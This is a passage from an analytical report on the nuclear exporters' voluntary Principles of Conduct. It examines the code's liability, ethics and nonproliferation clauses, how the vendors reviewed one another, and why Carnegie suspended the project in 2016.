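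A national law alone protects the vendor less well than a treaty, because the customer state's parliament can stop its own courts from hearing a claim against the vendor but cannot bind courts elsewhere. Victims in a neighbouring country might still sue there, or a lawyer might bring a case in the vendor's home country. A treaty closes this gap between the countries that have joined it. The Convention on Supplementary Compensation is open to every state and requires each member to make at least 300 million special drawing rights, an International Monetary Fund accounting unit, available for victims (about $411 million in May 2020). With enough members, an international fund could provide roughly as much again. Even the combined sum is small beside the tens of billions of dollars paid after Fukushima. The Principles give no figure and refer only to "current international standards".

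India's recent laws show how much vendors care about this protection. Its 2010 liability act gave operators extensive rights to recover money from equipment suppliers after an accident, according to World Nuclear News' *India's nuclear-focused SHANTI Bill completes legislative process*. India replaced the act in December 2025 (Sharma 2026, *Shanti Act Advances Reform, Streamlines and Dilutes Liability*). The new law narrows supplier liability. An operator can still recover from a supplier if a written contract allows it or if somebody intended to cause the damage, according to Mondaq's *Shanti Act 2025 key reforms and liability framework*. CSIS's *Back in Play* treats supplier liability as removed, not just narrowed, and concludes that American companies can now compete in India.

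The older Indian law would have been a difficult case under the Principles because Clause 4.1.3 concerns claims by victims, and the text does not mention an operator's right to recover from its supplier afterwards. A vendor could have argued that the operator was not "exclusively liable" under such a law, or accepted the risk and signed.

Channelling also has critics. The 2010 article *Channelling of Nuclear Third Party Liability towards the Operator* raised the question of whether the architects and engineers of nuclear plants should also be liable, since suppliers escape claims whatever they contributed to an accident. In their code, the vendors made their own exemption one of the conditions of a good liability law. This condition is valuable to victims, but it is also the one from which vendors gain most directly.

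### Ethics

Principle 6 mostly concerns the vendor's own behaviour, so the vendor can follow it without waiting for a customer or a government. Vendors undertake to meet the "highest ethical standards" in dealing with regulators and customers, promote worker safety and take sustainable development into account. Under clause 6.5, they also undertake to work with the customer to inform and consult nearby communities about the project and its likely effects. In the July 2012 text, vendors only sought to do these things.

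Clause 6.6, the most concrete, asks each vendor to have an internal programme against corruption and conflicts of interest and to seek a similar commitment from its customer. Reactor contracts are worth billions of dollars and often involve officials on both sides, so bribery is an obvious risk. An outsider could at least check whether a company has such a programme, which is much easier than checking whether it has kept a promise to consider sustainable development.

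Clauses 6.7 and 6.8 cover labour and human rights, including the right to form a union and bargain collectively. In the preamble, the vendors also promise to comply with the customer state's laws when they export, and some countries ban independent unions. The code has no rule for which promise takes priority if they conflict. Clause 6.8 adds only that states are responsible for protecting human rights. Under clause 6.9, vendors encourage their suppliers and subcontractors to respect the same commitments.

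### A first-time buyer

Suppose a country without reactors wants to buy one. Its government has drafted a nuclear law, but parliament has not passed it. The country has not joined the Convention on Nuclear Safety and has no law on compensation for nuclear accidents. A vendor that has adopted the Principles is deciding whether to sign the contract.

The draft law would not stop the sale, because Clause 1.2 allows a legal system that is still under development if it follows the IAEA's guidance. The vendor would read the draft, check whether it creates a regulator with real powers, and ask for the government's self-assessment or, better, an IAEA review. The vendor might reasonably conclude that the law will probably pass within a year, while another might reasonably decide to wait because parliament has rejected two earlier drafts.

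The Convention on Nuclear Safety is an even smaller obstacle. A government can meet clause 1.1 by stating in a letter that it will join before the plant starts operating, and construction takes years, so it has plenty of time. If the government refuses to join at all, the vendor's expectation has not been met and the vendor should not sign the contract. Iran or North Korea could have met the clause by declaring that it intended to join, so AFP overstated the clause's effect when it reported in 2011 that it would rule out both countries.

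The deadline for the missing liability law is stricter. The vendor can sign now only if it reasonably judges that a suitable law will be in force before fuel is delivered. A bill with a timetable and broad political support might be enough. If the government has no plans to legislate, or insists that suppliers pay victims directly, the vendor cannot honestly reach that judgment, so it cannot make the sale under Principle 4.

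The vendor would also have to check for gaps beyond the three it already knows about. If the government picked the site without considering severe accidents, the vendor would have to delay the contract under clause 1.4 until somebody had done that work, and possibly until the government had chosen another site. The vendor would have to use its judgment on security and waste. The country needs to provide its design basis threat in time for the vendor to finish the design, and it needs a credible waste plan, but a promise can be enough at signing. The vendor would separately need an export licence, and Principle 5 covers nonproliferation.

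The sale could therefore go ahead despite all three gaps, but only if the government makes promises that a reasonable person could believe.

A harder problem arises if the liability bill fails after construction has begun, six months before the fuel is due. The Principles require the vendor to make a judgment before signing the contract, which it did, but they do not require it to stop work or withhold the fuel. A careful vendor would have made fuel delivery conditional on the new law in the contract. It has a strong reason to do so for liability, because it could otherwise face claims from the public. It has less reason to interrupt a multibillion-dollar project if the government has not finished its waste plan or has put off joining a safety treaty.

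### Does the code go beyond national law?

The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace writes on its project page that the code "often exceeds national laws and regulations" and so raises standards around the world. Perkovich and Radzinsky more modestly describe its content as existing best practices rather than new ones. At the launch, Perkovich spoke of "identifying and aggregating" universal standards, according to Carnegie's *Announcing the Nuclear Power Plant Exporters’ Principles of Conduct* (2011). JAIF writes in a single paragraph both that every element conforms to national laws and international norms and that the norms exceed legal requirements.

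These statements are compatible because an existing standard can still go beyond what the law requires of a particular company. For example, the IAEA had already published its design requirements, and the vendors added nothing to their content. But a vendor that follows them everywhere under clause 1.5.4 does more than the law requires in any country that has not adopted them. The clause adds nothing where the customer's regulator already enforces equivalent rules.

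The code's conditions on the customer state go further than the treaties on safety, security and waste, which generally do not stop a vendor from selling to a country that has not joined them. The clearest example is the 2005 amendment on physical protection, which a vendor was supposed to ask about even when its own government had not ratified it.

Other parts of the code go very little beyond vendors' existing legal duties or commercial interests. Complying with export law, meeting the customer state's safety regulations and discouraging bribery were already legal duties in most of the countries concerned. Vendors can sell the advice described in clauses 1.11 and 2.9 to 2.12 as a service.

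Carnegie's claim is therefore fair for a sale to a country with few nuclear laws but weak for a sale to France or the United States. Olivier Loubière, who advised AREVA on business ethics, made a similar point to AFP at the launch, saying he expected the Principles to matter much more in countries taking up nuclear power for the first time. But in those countries the clauses also rely most on promises about the future, and the vendor decides whether to believe those promises even though it wants the order.

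## What does the code add to nonproliferation controls?

Under Principles 1 to 4, a vendor examines the customer's country before signing a contract, but Principle 5, on nonproliferation, contains no such test. Each vendor recognises that its government permits reactor exports only for peaceful use and has export laws to that effect. The vendor declares that it is bound by this policy and exports only as those laws allow. These opening promises add almost nothing, because the laws already bound the companies.

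The preamble goes a little further by committing the Nuclear Power Plant and Reactor Exporters to comply strictly with the Nuclear Suppliers Group guidelines themselves, which governments can interpret generously. *Stronger International Safeguards as a Condition of Supply to Nuclear Energy Programs* (Bowen, 2021) describes one such case. The guidelines exempt older agreements from the requirement for full-scope safeguards. When China joined the group in 2004, it reportedly declared that two reactors for Pakistan fell under this exemption. In 2010 it announced two more on the same ground, which drew criticism. If the vendor, CNNC, had adopted the Principles and taken the preamble literally, it would have had to decide for itself whether the exemption applied, but it never adopted them.

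### Design, peaceful use and accounting

Under clause 5.1, vendors "pay special attention to and promote" designs that resist proliferation, and they take IAEA safeguards requirements into account. Inspectors rely on seals, cameras and detectors. A designer can help them by leaving a clear view of the spent fuel pool and limiting the routes by which fuel can leave the building, which is much easier to do before construction. Export licensing is mainly about who receives the equipment and why, so the clause adds attention to plant design. But the code doesn't define proliferation resistance, and a vendor can promote one design while selling another. AFP overstated the commitment when it reported that the code required vendors to adopt such designs.

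Clause 5.2 covers two kinds of equipment the vendor has delivered: "trigger list" items, which are nuclear items whose export requires safeguards, and sensitive dual-use items, which also have ordinary industrial uses. Vendors again pay "special attention" to whether the customer uses these items only for peaceful purposes, taking account of the terms in their contracts and in agreements between the two governments. Those terms would apply without the code, and the clause does not commit a vendor to any particular action, such as asking for a follow-up visit.

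Under clause 5.3, the vendor asks the customer to commit to setting up a system of accounting for nuclear material at the plant and a safeguards approach that fits the customer's IAEA obligations. A state with a full-scope safeguards agreement already has to keep such accounts. The vendor's request could still help in a country with no reactors, where the new operator's staff may never have kept these records. If the customer declines, the vendor can still go ahead with the sale.

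### Warnings between competitors

Under Clause 5.4, the most original part of Principle 5, a vendor with serious nonproliferation concerns about something it has supplied informs its own government and, "as appropriate", other vendors that have adopted the Principles. Reporting to the government is close to what a careful exporter would do anyway, but warning competitors is new, because export law gives companies no general duty to tell rivals about a suspicious customer.

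There was a good argument for such warnings because companies in many cases knew more than governments about suspected illegitimate buyers, according to Hund and Seward's *Self-Regulation to Promote Nonproliferation* (2011). The paper drew on research at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, much of it with makers of dual-use goods. It found that companies were reluctant to share this knowledge because they worried about losing proprietary information, appearing to break competition law, and being blamed for illicit requests they reported to the government.

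The code gives no guidance on what a vendor may include in a warning to its competitors. Suppose a vendor's engineers find during maintenance at a plant that a pump they supplied has gone to a site that the IAEA does not inspect. The vendor could probably tell its competitors which country was involved, what kind of equipment was missing and why it was worried. It could not safely mention prices, contract terms or its own plans to keep selling there. Proposing that they all stop otherwise legal sales to the customer would be riskier still, since it could look like a boycott.

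Secrecy rules would further limit what the vendor could share. The contract may require the vendor to keep the customer's affairs confidential. If the concern came from the vendor's government, the information may be classified. An American company, for example, may need an export licence to send technical details about the equipment to a Russian one. A cautious vendor would consult its lawyers and its government first, and by then the government could warn other governments directly.

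Hund and Seward proposed a way around some of these problems. Companies would report illicit requests anonymously to a third party, which would alert all its members, suggest that nobody fill the order and pass the information to US officials. The vendors created nothing like this under clause 5.4. The clause also covers only equipment, materials and technology that the vendor has already provided, so it leaves out suspicious enquiries from buyers who never became customers. Hund and Seward were mainly concerned with such enquiries, and this is where a warning would be most useful to the next company the buyer approached.

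The IAEA is not among the recipients either. In July 2008, three months before the drafting began, Goldschmidt (2008) testified that the agency's secretariat had recommended that all states give it information on procurement enquiries, refused exports and relevant reports from commercial suppliers. The secretariat wanted this information to help it detect undeclared nuclear activities. Goldschmidt then advised the vendors on their code, but under clause 5.4 a warning reaches the IAEA only if a government forwards it.

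Neither the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace nor JAIF mentions any use of clause 5.4 in its account of the project. This is weak evidence that nobody used it, since a vendor would have good reason to keep a warning confidential. But without a reported use, outsiders have no basis for crediting the clause with any effect.

### What happens after a serious breach

Clause 5.5 applies when a vendor learns of events that raise serious concerns about compliance with the nonproliferation regime as a whole. Appendix A gives four examples:

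- **A.1:** A state gives notice that it is withdrawing from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, or unilaterally ends or suspends a safeguards agreement.
- **A.2:** The IAEA finds that a state's obstruction or lack of cooperation prevents it from fully applying safeguards or verifying that no nuclear material has been diverted.
- **A.3:** The IAEA finds a state in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement.
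- **A.4:** A state tests a nuclear explosive device.

In any of these cases, the vendor consults its government and follows the government's instructions. It does not promise to suspend deliveries in the meantime, or to do anything if no instructions come. All four events are also likely to be public, or known to governments before a company learns of them.

Iran's case shows how little the appendix requires. The IAEA's board had found the country in non-compliance in 2005, so the event in A.3 had already occurred when Atomstroyexport adopted the Principles in September 2011. The company was then bringing Iran's Bushehr reactor into service with the Russian government's support, and UN sanctions exempted reactors of that type. Atomstroyexport could therefore finish the plant and comply fully with clause 5.5. There were respectable arguments for finishing it, but governments weighed them,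 and the code did not influence the outcome.

Principle 5 and Appendix A are the same in the January 2013 version, published by AREVA's successor Framatome (2013), as in the 2015 text. The vendors made other changes in the three revisions between them, including adding cyber-attacks to the principle on security.

### The missing conditions

The code's largest omission on nonproliferation is the Additional Protocol, an agreement that helps IAEA inspectors establish that a state has declared all its nuclear material. It gives them more information and wider access than a basic safeguards agreement, which lets them check the material a state has declared. The agency's board approved the model text in 1997, after Iraq had run a secret weapons programme and North Korea had separated plutonium without declaring it.

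In Principle 5, vendors only "welcome" it when their governments require a customer state to have the protocol in force and to run effective export controls of its own. A vendor can therefore sell a reactor to a country without the protocol and still comply fully with the code. This also makes Appendix A less useful. IAEA inspectors have less access in such a country, so the agency is less likely to discover a secret programme and make the findings in A.2 and A.3.

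The vendors also set no condition on enrichment or reprocessing. Enrichment concentrates uranium-235, and reprocessing separates plutonium from spent fuel. Both can serve civilian or weapons programmes. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies*, the IAEA considers roughly eight kilograms of plutonium enough that the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. A large power reactor produces many times that amount each year, but the plutonium remains in highly radioactive spent fuel unless somebody reprocesses the fuel.

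JAIF says that commercial plants like those the vendors export "are not sources of nuclear weapons proliferation". That claim is reasonable for a reactor under safeguards in a country that cannot reprocess the fuel, but much less so if the customer plans to build a reprocessing plant. Principle 5 does not call on vendors to ask about such plans, and the principle on waste even lists "treat/recycle" among the acceptable ways to manage spent fuel.

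### The same argument among governments

Governments had been debating these conditions for years. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Road Ahead for Export Controls*, the Nuclear Suppliers Group was created partly to stop suppliers from competing by offering weak nonproliferation terms. France, for instance, had been supplying Spain with a reactor without requiring IAEA safeguards. The group made full-scope safeguards a general condition of supply in 1992. In 2000 it encouraged states to adopt the Additional Protocol, and by 2005 it was discussing whether to make the protocol a condition of supply. Bowen found that its members had still not agreed to do so in August 2021.

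The group decides by consensus, and some members would have lost access to imports for their own reactors. Argentina and Brazil had not signed a protocol, and Belarus had signed one but not brought it into force. China was supplying Pakistan, which had no protocol either. Many developing countries objected that the nonproliferation treaty gives them a right to peaceful nuclear technology. Bowen suggested exempting existing contracts or giving countries several years to comply, and acknowledged that an exemption could lead to more disputes like the one over Pakistan.

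Members did agree on a narrower rule in June 2011, three months before the launch of the Principles. It covers exports of enrichment and reprocessing technology, and Hibbs (2011) called it a "patchwork compromise". The recipient must have an Additional Protocol or, until it does, a regional safeguards arrangement approved by the IAEA's board. This alternative suited Argentina and Brazil. In Appendix B of the 2015 text, the vendors still cite the 2007 version of the supplier guidelines, which predates this rule.

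Carnegie published criticism of that compromise while it was running the vendors' talks. In August 2010, a Carnegie commentator argued that exempting the two countries undermined efforts to make the protocol the global standard for verification (Carnegie Endowment, 2010). A second commentary made the case that a regional arrangement could not replace the protocol (Carnegie Endowment, 2011). These were individual analysts' views, but they show that people at Carnegie understood the protocol's importance. The protocol's weak position in the code more likely reflects what the vendors would accept.

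Some governments have set stricter terms on their own. Certain recent Japanese and American cooperation agreements make the protocol a prerequisite, according to Hiroshima for Peace, a Japanese disarmament website. The United Arab Emirates also gave up enrichment and reprocessing in its 2009 agreement with the United States, a combination that American officials call the "gold standard".

The United States has now departed from that standard. Under a law passed for 2020, the president must explain to Congress why an agreement without the Additional Protocol would serve American security, according to FDD (2026), a Washington think tank. The Trump administration sent such a report on Saudi Arabia in November 2025. It proposed a bilateral safeguards agreement in place of the protocol, according to Arms Control Today's *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal*. The senior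 Republican and senior Democrat on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee had called for the gold standard, the Arms Control Association reported. The two governments nevertheless signed an agreement in July 2026 that would let Saudi Arabia enrich uranium and reprocess spent fuel, according to Al-Monitor (2026). On 3 December, AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) reported that the agreement was expected to take effect later that month.

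Opposition to supply conditions has also grown at the United Nations. According to SIPRI (2025), a Swedish research institute, China sponsored General Assembly resolutions criticising such controls in 2021, 2022 and 2024, although it is a member of the suppliers' group. SIPRI reports that support increased each time.

An American company that still followed the Principles could sell reactors to Saudi Arabia under the new agreement. The company has promised to welcome the Additional Protocol when its government requires it, but that promise doesn't oblige the company to object when the government drops the requirement.

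### Should the vendors have gone further?

The vendors had good reasons to defer to governments. States make nonproliferation treaties, have intelligence about secret programmes and can punish violations. A company that demanded more than its own government could undercut that government's diplomacy. At the launch, Mathews spoke of the "preeminent regulatory role of governments", according to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Export rules already concentrated on proliferation, so the code had more to contribute on other subjects.

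But governments are also responsible for nuclear safety, physical protection and liability law, and the vendors still agreed to examine a customer's laws and treaty commitments on those subjects before signing. Deference to states therefore does not fully explain why Principle 5 has no such test. Of the six principles, it has the least content on the questions that matter most in choosing a customer. Nuclear Monitor's complaint that the vendors were promising to obey existing rules is largely right about this principle, except for the attention to safeguards in design and the warning between competitors.

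A more likely explanation is that the vendors' governments disagreed about the Additional Protocol, and a firm condition would have forced some companies to oppose their own governments. Russia was the hardest case, and Levite and Dalton (2017) reported in *Leveling Up the Nuclear Trade Playing Field* that it explicitly refused to make even existing standards a condition of supply. Six years after Levite helped launch the Principles, he and Dalton proposed a norm that countries should not produce more fissile material than they reasonably need for civilian use, and they looked mainly to governments to develop it.

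The vendors could still have used the mild wording from clause 1.1 and accepted a stated intention to join. Belarus, which had already signed a protocol, could easily have met that condition. It would have been an obstacle only for countries unwilling to state that intention, and Argentina, Brazil and Egypt had not even signed a protocol.

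## How did the vendors check one another, and why did the process end?

The Principles contain no procedure for checking whether a vendor follows them, so the vendors set one up separately. Each company assessed its own conduct and described its methods to its competitors about twice a year. A small secretariat then published a summary that named no company.

### Inside the companies

According to Perkovich and Radzinsky, companies that adopted the Principles agreed to write internal procedures for applying them at every level of the business and to educate their employees about the code. In December 2013, three Japanese adopters, Hitachi-GE, Toshiba and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, described these duties to the Japan Atomic Energy Commission, which advises the Japanese government. Their handout, *原子力発電所輸出者の為の行動原則* (2013), adds that a company had to update its own rules whenever the vendors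 revised the Principles.

The minutes of the hearing, the Japan Atomic Energy Commission's *第４５回原子力委員会定例会議議事録* (2013), describe what the three had done so far. Mitsubishi told its staff about the Principles, then turned them into a checklist that employees pursuing a new sale used to see whether the deal would be consistent with the company's promises. Hitachi-GE had a checklist too. The president of Toshiba's power systems division had formally adopted the code, and the company was training its export staff. But two years after the launch, Toshiba was still working out how to fit such a technical document into its internal rules.

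A checklist makes it harder to forget a question, such as whether the customer has a plan for its waste, but it doesn't establish how much evidence is enough or who decides when the sales team and the engineers disagree. Mitsubishi's representative said that the Japanese vendors had always followed such practices, and that the company had the checklist so it could explain its compliance to outsiders.

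The three companies had little experience with the hardest clauses, which depend on the customer. Masahito Yoshimura of Hitachi-GE said that none of their big export projects had reached construction. He gave the design basis threat as an example of a difficulty to come. Governments restrict access to it, so a vendor would have to negotiate for it while the project was already under way. When a commissioner asked about the clause on managing spent fuel, Mitsubishi's representative admitted that some clauses were difficult to carry out. He said the vendors had discussed what they could do during the drafting, and had promised only to try where they did not control the result.

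### The review meetings

At each review meeting, the companies presented their self-assessments, and the other vendors, the outside experts and Carnegie's staff could ask questions. The companies also discussed problems and borrowed one another's solutions. Perkovich and Radzinsky compare this with the peer review under the Convention on Nuclear Safety. They expected companies to comply because colleagues would question them and everyone was willing to learn.

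The secretariat arranged the meetings, answered questions from the public and briefed governments and other organisations. The adopters paid for the secretariat and the meetings in equal annual shares. Twice a year, the secretariat was supposed to publish the main points of the discussion as a "generic implementation report", with anything that identified a company removed. It had published one by late 2012, and a second was forthcoming. Carnegie's and JAIF's project pages both keep the code available but don't include these reports. The Japanese hearing is a better guide to what particular adopters did anyway, because the reports didn't identify companies.

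The secretariat's start date is unclear. Perkovich and Radzinsky give January 2011, which would fit the original plan to launch the code that March. However, the Sloan Foundation's 2011 grant was partly meant to help the vendors create an independent secretariat after the launch. According to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Levite said at the launch that the vendors would take over running the process day to day after a meeting in Moscow that December. The secretariat may have existed formally but done little for most of 2011, or the date may be an error for January 2012.

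The vendors met six times in a little under three years, and each time they changed the text.

| Date | Place | Known results |
|---|---|---|
| December 2011 | Moscow | First review meeting, planned to settle how the reviews would work |
| July 2012 | Pittsburgh | Adopters reported that the technical detail confused some staff; Babcock & Wilcox joined that month |
| January 2013 | Tokyo | The ethics clauses became firmer, from "seek to" to "undertake to" |
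| September 2013 | Toronto | A reference to the operators' guidance on safety culture; updated competition guidelines |
| March 2014 | Brussels | Further revisions; the planned theme was what vendors expect of countries new to nuclear power |
| October 2014 | Seoul | The last dated revision, in force from January 2015 |

The Toronto meeting is the best documented. According to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *World's Leading Nuclear Power Plant Exporting Companies Hold Fourth Meeting to Review* (2013), the vendors attending "included" Babcock & Wilcox, Candu Energy, Hitachi-GE, GE Hitachi, Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, Rusatom Overseas and Toshiba. The list omits five of the twelve adopters: AREVA, ATMEA, KEPCO, Westinghouse and Mitsubishi's American subsidiary, Mitsubishi Nuclear Energy Systems.

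The list makes attendance two years after the launch look worse than it was. Toshiba owned most of Westinghouse at the time, and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries was the parent of one missing company and half-owner of another. Of the missing companies, only AREVA and KEPCO had no parent or affiliate present, and the list may not be complete, since it is introduced with the word "included". Still, Toshiba could hardly answer detailed questions about how Westinghouse's sales staff in Pittsburgh applied the code. KEPCO may well have returned by the following autumn, when the group met in South Korea.

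The vendors also invited outsiders. In Toronto they heard from the head of Canada's nuclear regulator, the president of the World Association of Nuclear Operators, and the director of the World Institute for Nuclear Security. Yoshimura told the commission in Tokyo that guests from the operators' association, the IAEA and regulators had found the exchange valuable. But Carnegie's release names no IAEA official among the guests, and reports that the vendors repeated their invitation to the agency. Yoshimura may have been thinking of Richard Meserve, who chaired an IAEA advisory group.

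Hitachi-GE, Toshiba and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries say that the United Arab Emirates' ambassador to the IAEA attended the drafting talks, but their list of guests at the first four review meetings includes no one from a customer's government and no critic of the industry. The people most likely to say that a vendor had failed to consult a community, or had believed an implausible promise, were therefore absent.

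Shunsuke Kondo, who chaired the Japanese commission, asked whether the code should also cover operators. He said exporters had no authority over their customers, so it would be better if both sides adopted the same rules. Yoshimura replied that on a real project the operator is the buyer and the vendor is the seller, and that a joint code would blur their separate responsibilities. He preferred a forum where vendors, operators and regulators could disagree.

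### What the vendors could not check

Competition law limited the questions vendors could ask one another, as it had during the drafting, and Yoshimura said that decisions about individual projects remained with each company. A vendor could therefore show its rivals a blank checklist and explain how employees used it, but could not easily show them a completed one for a sale that two vendors were trying to win.

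But the completed checklist is what matters under the Principles, because most of the conditions on a customer state depend on the vendor's "reasonable judgment". Suppose a vendor decides that a government will pass a liability law before the fuel arrives, and competitors who know the country well think this absurd. At a review meeting they could discuss how to assess draft legislation in general, but discussing this particular government would come close to discussing whether to sell to it.

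The vendors did not appoint an outside auditor, who could have avoided much of this problem by examining the files in confidence and reporting only on whether the company had followed its procedures. Perkovich and Radzinsky call self-assessment without published findings the "lowest risk form of internal monitoring but also the least credible", and note that the Fair Labor Association in the apparel industry relied on independent monitors. The presentations and anonymous summaries made the vendors' process somewhat stronger than pure self-assessment, but all the information came from the companies.

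There was also no formal way to complain. A village near a planned reactor could have complained to the secretariat that the vendor had never consulted it, but no published rule required anyone to investigate or reply. In 2012 the vendors still intended to develop procedures for resolving concerns about implementation. In Toronto they discussed "guidelines and procedures" for applying the code more effectively, and the three Japanese companies reported afterwards that the group planned to make it more credible and transparent. Neither the 2015 text nor the Japanese companies' 2020 account of the code includes a complaints procedure.

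The Principles set no penalties and don't explain how the group could suspend or expel a company. The only remaining sanction was reputation, which was supposed to be the main reason to comply, but the anonymous reports weakened it. A bank choosing between two vendors could not use the reports to find out which had trained its staff and which had done nothing, so a careful company gained no advantage over a careless one.

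Tatsujiro Suzuki, the vice chairman of Japan's atomic energy commission, suggested that companies explain their work on the Principles to the public, just as they already published environmental reports. He admired the code and told the vendors they should advertise it more. Another commissioner, Etsuko Akiba, said she had never heard of it before that day. If a commissioner did not know about the code two years after its launch, the public was unlikely to reward a company for following it.

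### What the revisions changed

The vendors took the text itself more seriously than these gaps suggest. At their last three meetings, they concentrated on safety and security and left the wording on waste, liability and nonproliferation alone, as shown by a comparison of the January 2013 version, which Framatome still hosts, with the one the Nuclear Power Plant and Reactor Exporters agreed in Seoul.

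The largest addition in the 2015 text is clauses 1.8 to 1.10, which cover safety improvements to plants already in operation. In the 2013 version, the vendors' safety promises largely ended once a plant was running. Fukushima Daiichi was an old plant, so this was a sensible lesson to draw, although it came more than two years after the accident.

The vendors also tightened control of their suppliers. In 2013 they had promised to use components that met appropriate nuclear standards. By 2015, the components also had to meet the vendor's own specifications, and suppliers had to follow its quality assurance rules. This gave the vendor more responsibility, because it could no longer satisfy the clause merely by citing a general standard.

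In the principle on security, the vendors added cyber-attacks to the threats a customer state should analyse, cyber security to the features they build into a plant, and the protection of sensitive information to their guidance for operators. Other edits were much smaller. A customer state now had to be an "active" party to the main safety and security conventions, and had to meet the security conditions "in good faith" as well as in time. In a footnote, the vendors added that they "can also draw attention to" the guidance on safety culture that the operators' association had shared in Toronto.

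From 2014, the vendors' revisions took effect on the following 1 January instead of immediately. This was probably to help the people who had to rewrite checklists and training materials, since the group had been changing the text every six or seven months.

The revisions show that the meetings led to changes in the text, including changes the experts had advised. The revisions made the vendors' promises about their own products somewhat firmer. But the vendors did not change how anyone would verify those promises or add any condition that would be hard for a customer to meet.

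### Who joined later

Carnegie named ten adopters in 2011, and its final list has twelve. Babcock & Wilcox, which was developing a small reactor, was the only new vendor from outside the original corporate groups. Mitsubishi Nuclear Energy Systems belonged to an existing adopter. Rusatom Overseas replaced Atomstroyexport, and both were part of Rosatom, the Russian state nuclear company.

When the company joined in July 2012, the secretariat was trying to recruit other makers of small reactors. Some of them had never exported a power plant, so they could have adopted the code before they had habits to change. The vendors may have had these companies in mind when they added "and Reactor" to the title. No other small-reactor company appears on the final list.

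Yoshimura told the Japan Atomic Energy Commission that China was the only major exporting country without an adopter. He said that China National Nuclear Corporation, China Guangdong Nuclear Power and the State Nuclear Power Technology Corporation had sent observers to several meetings and were considering whether to join. The State Nuclear Power Technology Corporation also sent an observer to Toronto. None of the three adopted the code.

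As an observer, a Chinese company could learn how its competitors applied the Principles and meet senior foreign regulators, without making any promise or having to explain its own sales. The adopters presumably accepted this because they hoped to persuade Chinese companies to join, and refusing to admit them as observers would have made that less likely.

### Why did Carnegie suspend the project?

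The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace writes on its project page that it suspended the project in 2016, but gives no reason. The page does not mention any decision by the vendors to abandon the code, and the vendors did not have to do anything to remain on the list.

The process had probably slowed down before then. The vendors revised the text at all six meetings up to October 2014. Any revision in 2015 would have produced a new version in January 2016, but the last version is from January 2015. Either the vendors met in 2015 and changed nothing for the first time, or they had already stopped meeting. But one adopter was still promoting the code in March 2016, when Yoshimura presented it to members of the Japan Atomic Industrial Forum.

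Weak demand is one plausible reason the process ended. Carnegie had started the project during what the industry called a nuclear renaissance, but much of the expected business never arrived. A company with few foreign customers has little to report at a review meeting, and travel is an easy expense to cut. Perkovich and Radzinsky had predicted in 2012 that tight budgets would make it hard to keep senior managers interested. They had also feared that weak demand would tempt vendors to cut corners. If it did, the meetings became harder to justify when the Principles were more useful.

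Corporate restructuring fits the timing better. In 2015 AREVA agreed to sell its reactor business to the French utility EDF, Babcock & Wilcox split into two companies, and Toshiba admitted that it had overstated its profits for years. Managers at all three had more urgent problems than a voluntary code. In its release on the Toronto meeting, Carnegie had mentioned vendors that had "gone through a corporate transition", though it praised their progress. This explanation applies less well to KEPCO and Rosatom, which were not in similar trouble.

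Restructuring also tends to remove the people who understand a project. Perkovich and Radzinsky warned that even normal staff turnover would make it hard for large companies to preserve knowledge of the code. The process depended heavily on the people who had negotiated the text. Yoshimura spoke for Hitachi-GE in both 2013 and 2016, and the Japanese companies kept the code going longest. This is consistent with the warning, though one person's continuity proves very little.

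The break between Russia and the West is a weaker explanation. Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014, less than two weeks after the Brussels meeting, and relations never recovered. The break could easily have made it awkward for an American institute to host a Russian state company. But the vendors met again in Seoul that October, and Rusatom Overseas was still on Carnegie's list in 2016. If politics had been the main problem, one might have expected the Russians to leave first or the Western companies to continue without them.

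The vendors' dependence on Carnegie explains why the process did not continue after the suspension, but not why Carnegie suspended it. The vendors were supposed to take over after Moscow, and Yoshimura told the Japanese commission that the vendors were now running the follow-up themselves. But Carnegie still chaired the Toronto meeting and issued the press release. The adopters were already paying for the secretariat and the meetings, so a lack of foundation money should not have ended the process.

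Carnegie's neutrality would have been harder to replace than its money. Rosatom might have been put off by a meeting chaired by Westinghouse, and Westinghouse just as easily by one chaired by Rosatom. Competition authorities would also have been more suspicious of competitors who met without an outside chair. The vendors could have hired a law firm or asked another institute to take over, but there is no sign that they did. This suggests that by 2016 they did not value the meetings enough to make the effort.

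The process may also have ended because Carnegie decided that its staff could do more good elsewhere. That would have been reasonable, since by the end of 2014 the vendors had a mature text, most of the remaining changes were small, and the companies had heard one another's presentations several times. But a group that believed its work was finished would normally have said so rather than leave the reviews "suspended".

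The process most likely ended from a combination of several of these causes. Weak sales and restructuring reduced the companies' interest, and nobody was ready to replace Carnegie when it stepped back. The dates fit this explanation better than a sudden political break, but it remains an inference without a statement from Carnegie or one of the vendors.

### What remained after 2016

The Japanese adopters renewed their commitment in October 2020. In JAIF's *Nuclear Power Plant and Reactor Exporters' Principles of Conduct (NuPoC)* (2020), Hitachi-GE, Mitsubishi Heavy Industries and Toshiba's energy subsidiary promise to make sincere efforts to observe all six principles. JAIF published the statement as part of its work to help Japanese nuclear companies expand abroad, and included a link to a Mitsubishi web page about the company's activities under the code.

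The background paper published with it, JAIF's *NuPoC について* (2020), describes the code largely as if Carnegie had not suspended the project four years earlier. It says that each supplier applies its own internal controls, and that the companies will hold regular reviews to maintain public trust, update the text and invite new exporters to join. It does not mention the suspension or explain who would now organise a review. The companies appear to have reused the old description of the initiative, which Carnegie's page also preserves word for word.

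The statement is evidence that three companies still wanted to be associated with the Principles, but weaker evidence that they still used them. A company can keep using a checklist without Carnegie's help, and Mitsubishi and Hitachi-GE may have done so, but after the meetings stopped, nobody outside the companies was asking them about it.

In France, the code survived as a document for suppliers. AREVA's purchasing department had attached a "recommendation letter" to the January 2013 text, and Framatome, which took over AREVA's reactor business, still has it online. That version is three revisions out of date. It has no wording on cyber security and lacks the clause a supplier would most need to read, which subjects the supply chain to the vendor's quality assurance rules. A company actively applying the code would probably have replaced the old file, though it may do no harm, since Framatome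 presumably has up-to-date requirements on both subjects in its contracts.

### Carnegie's new proposal

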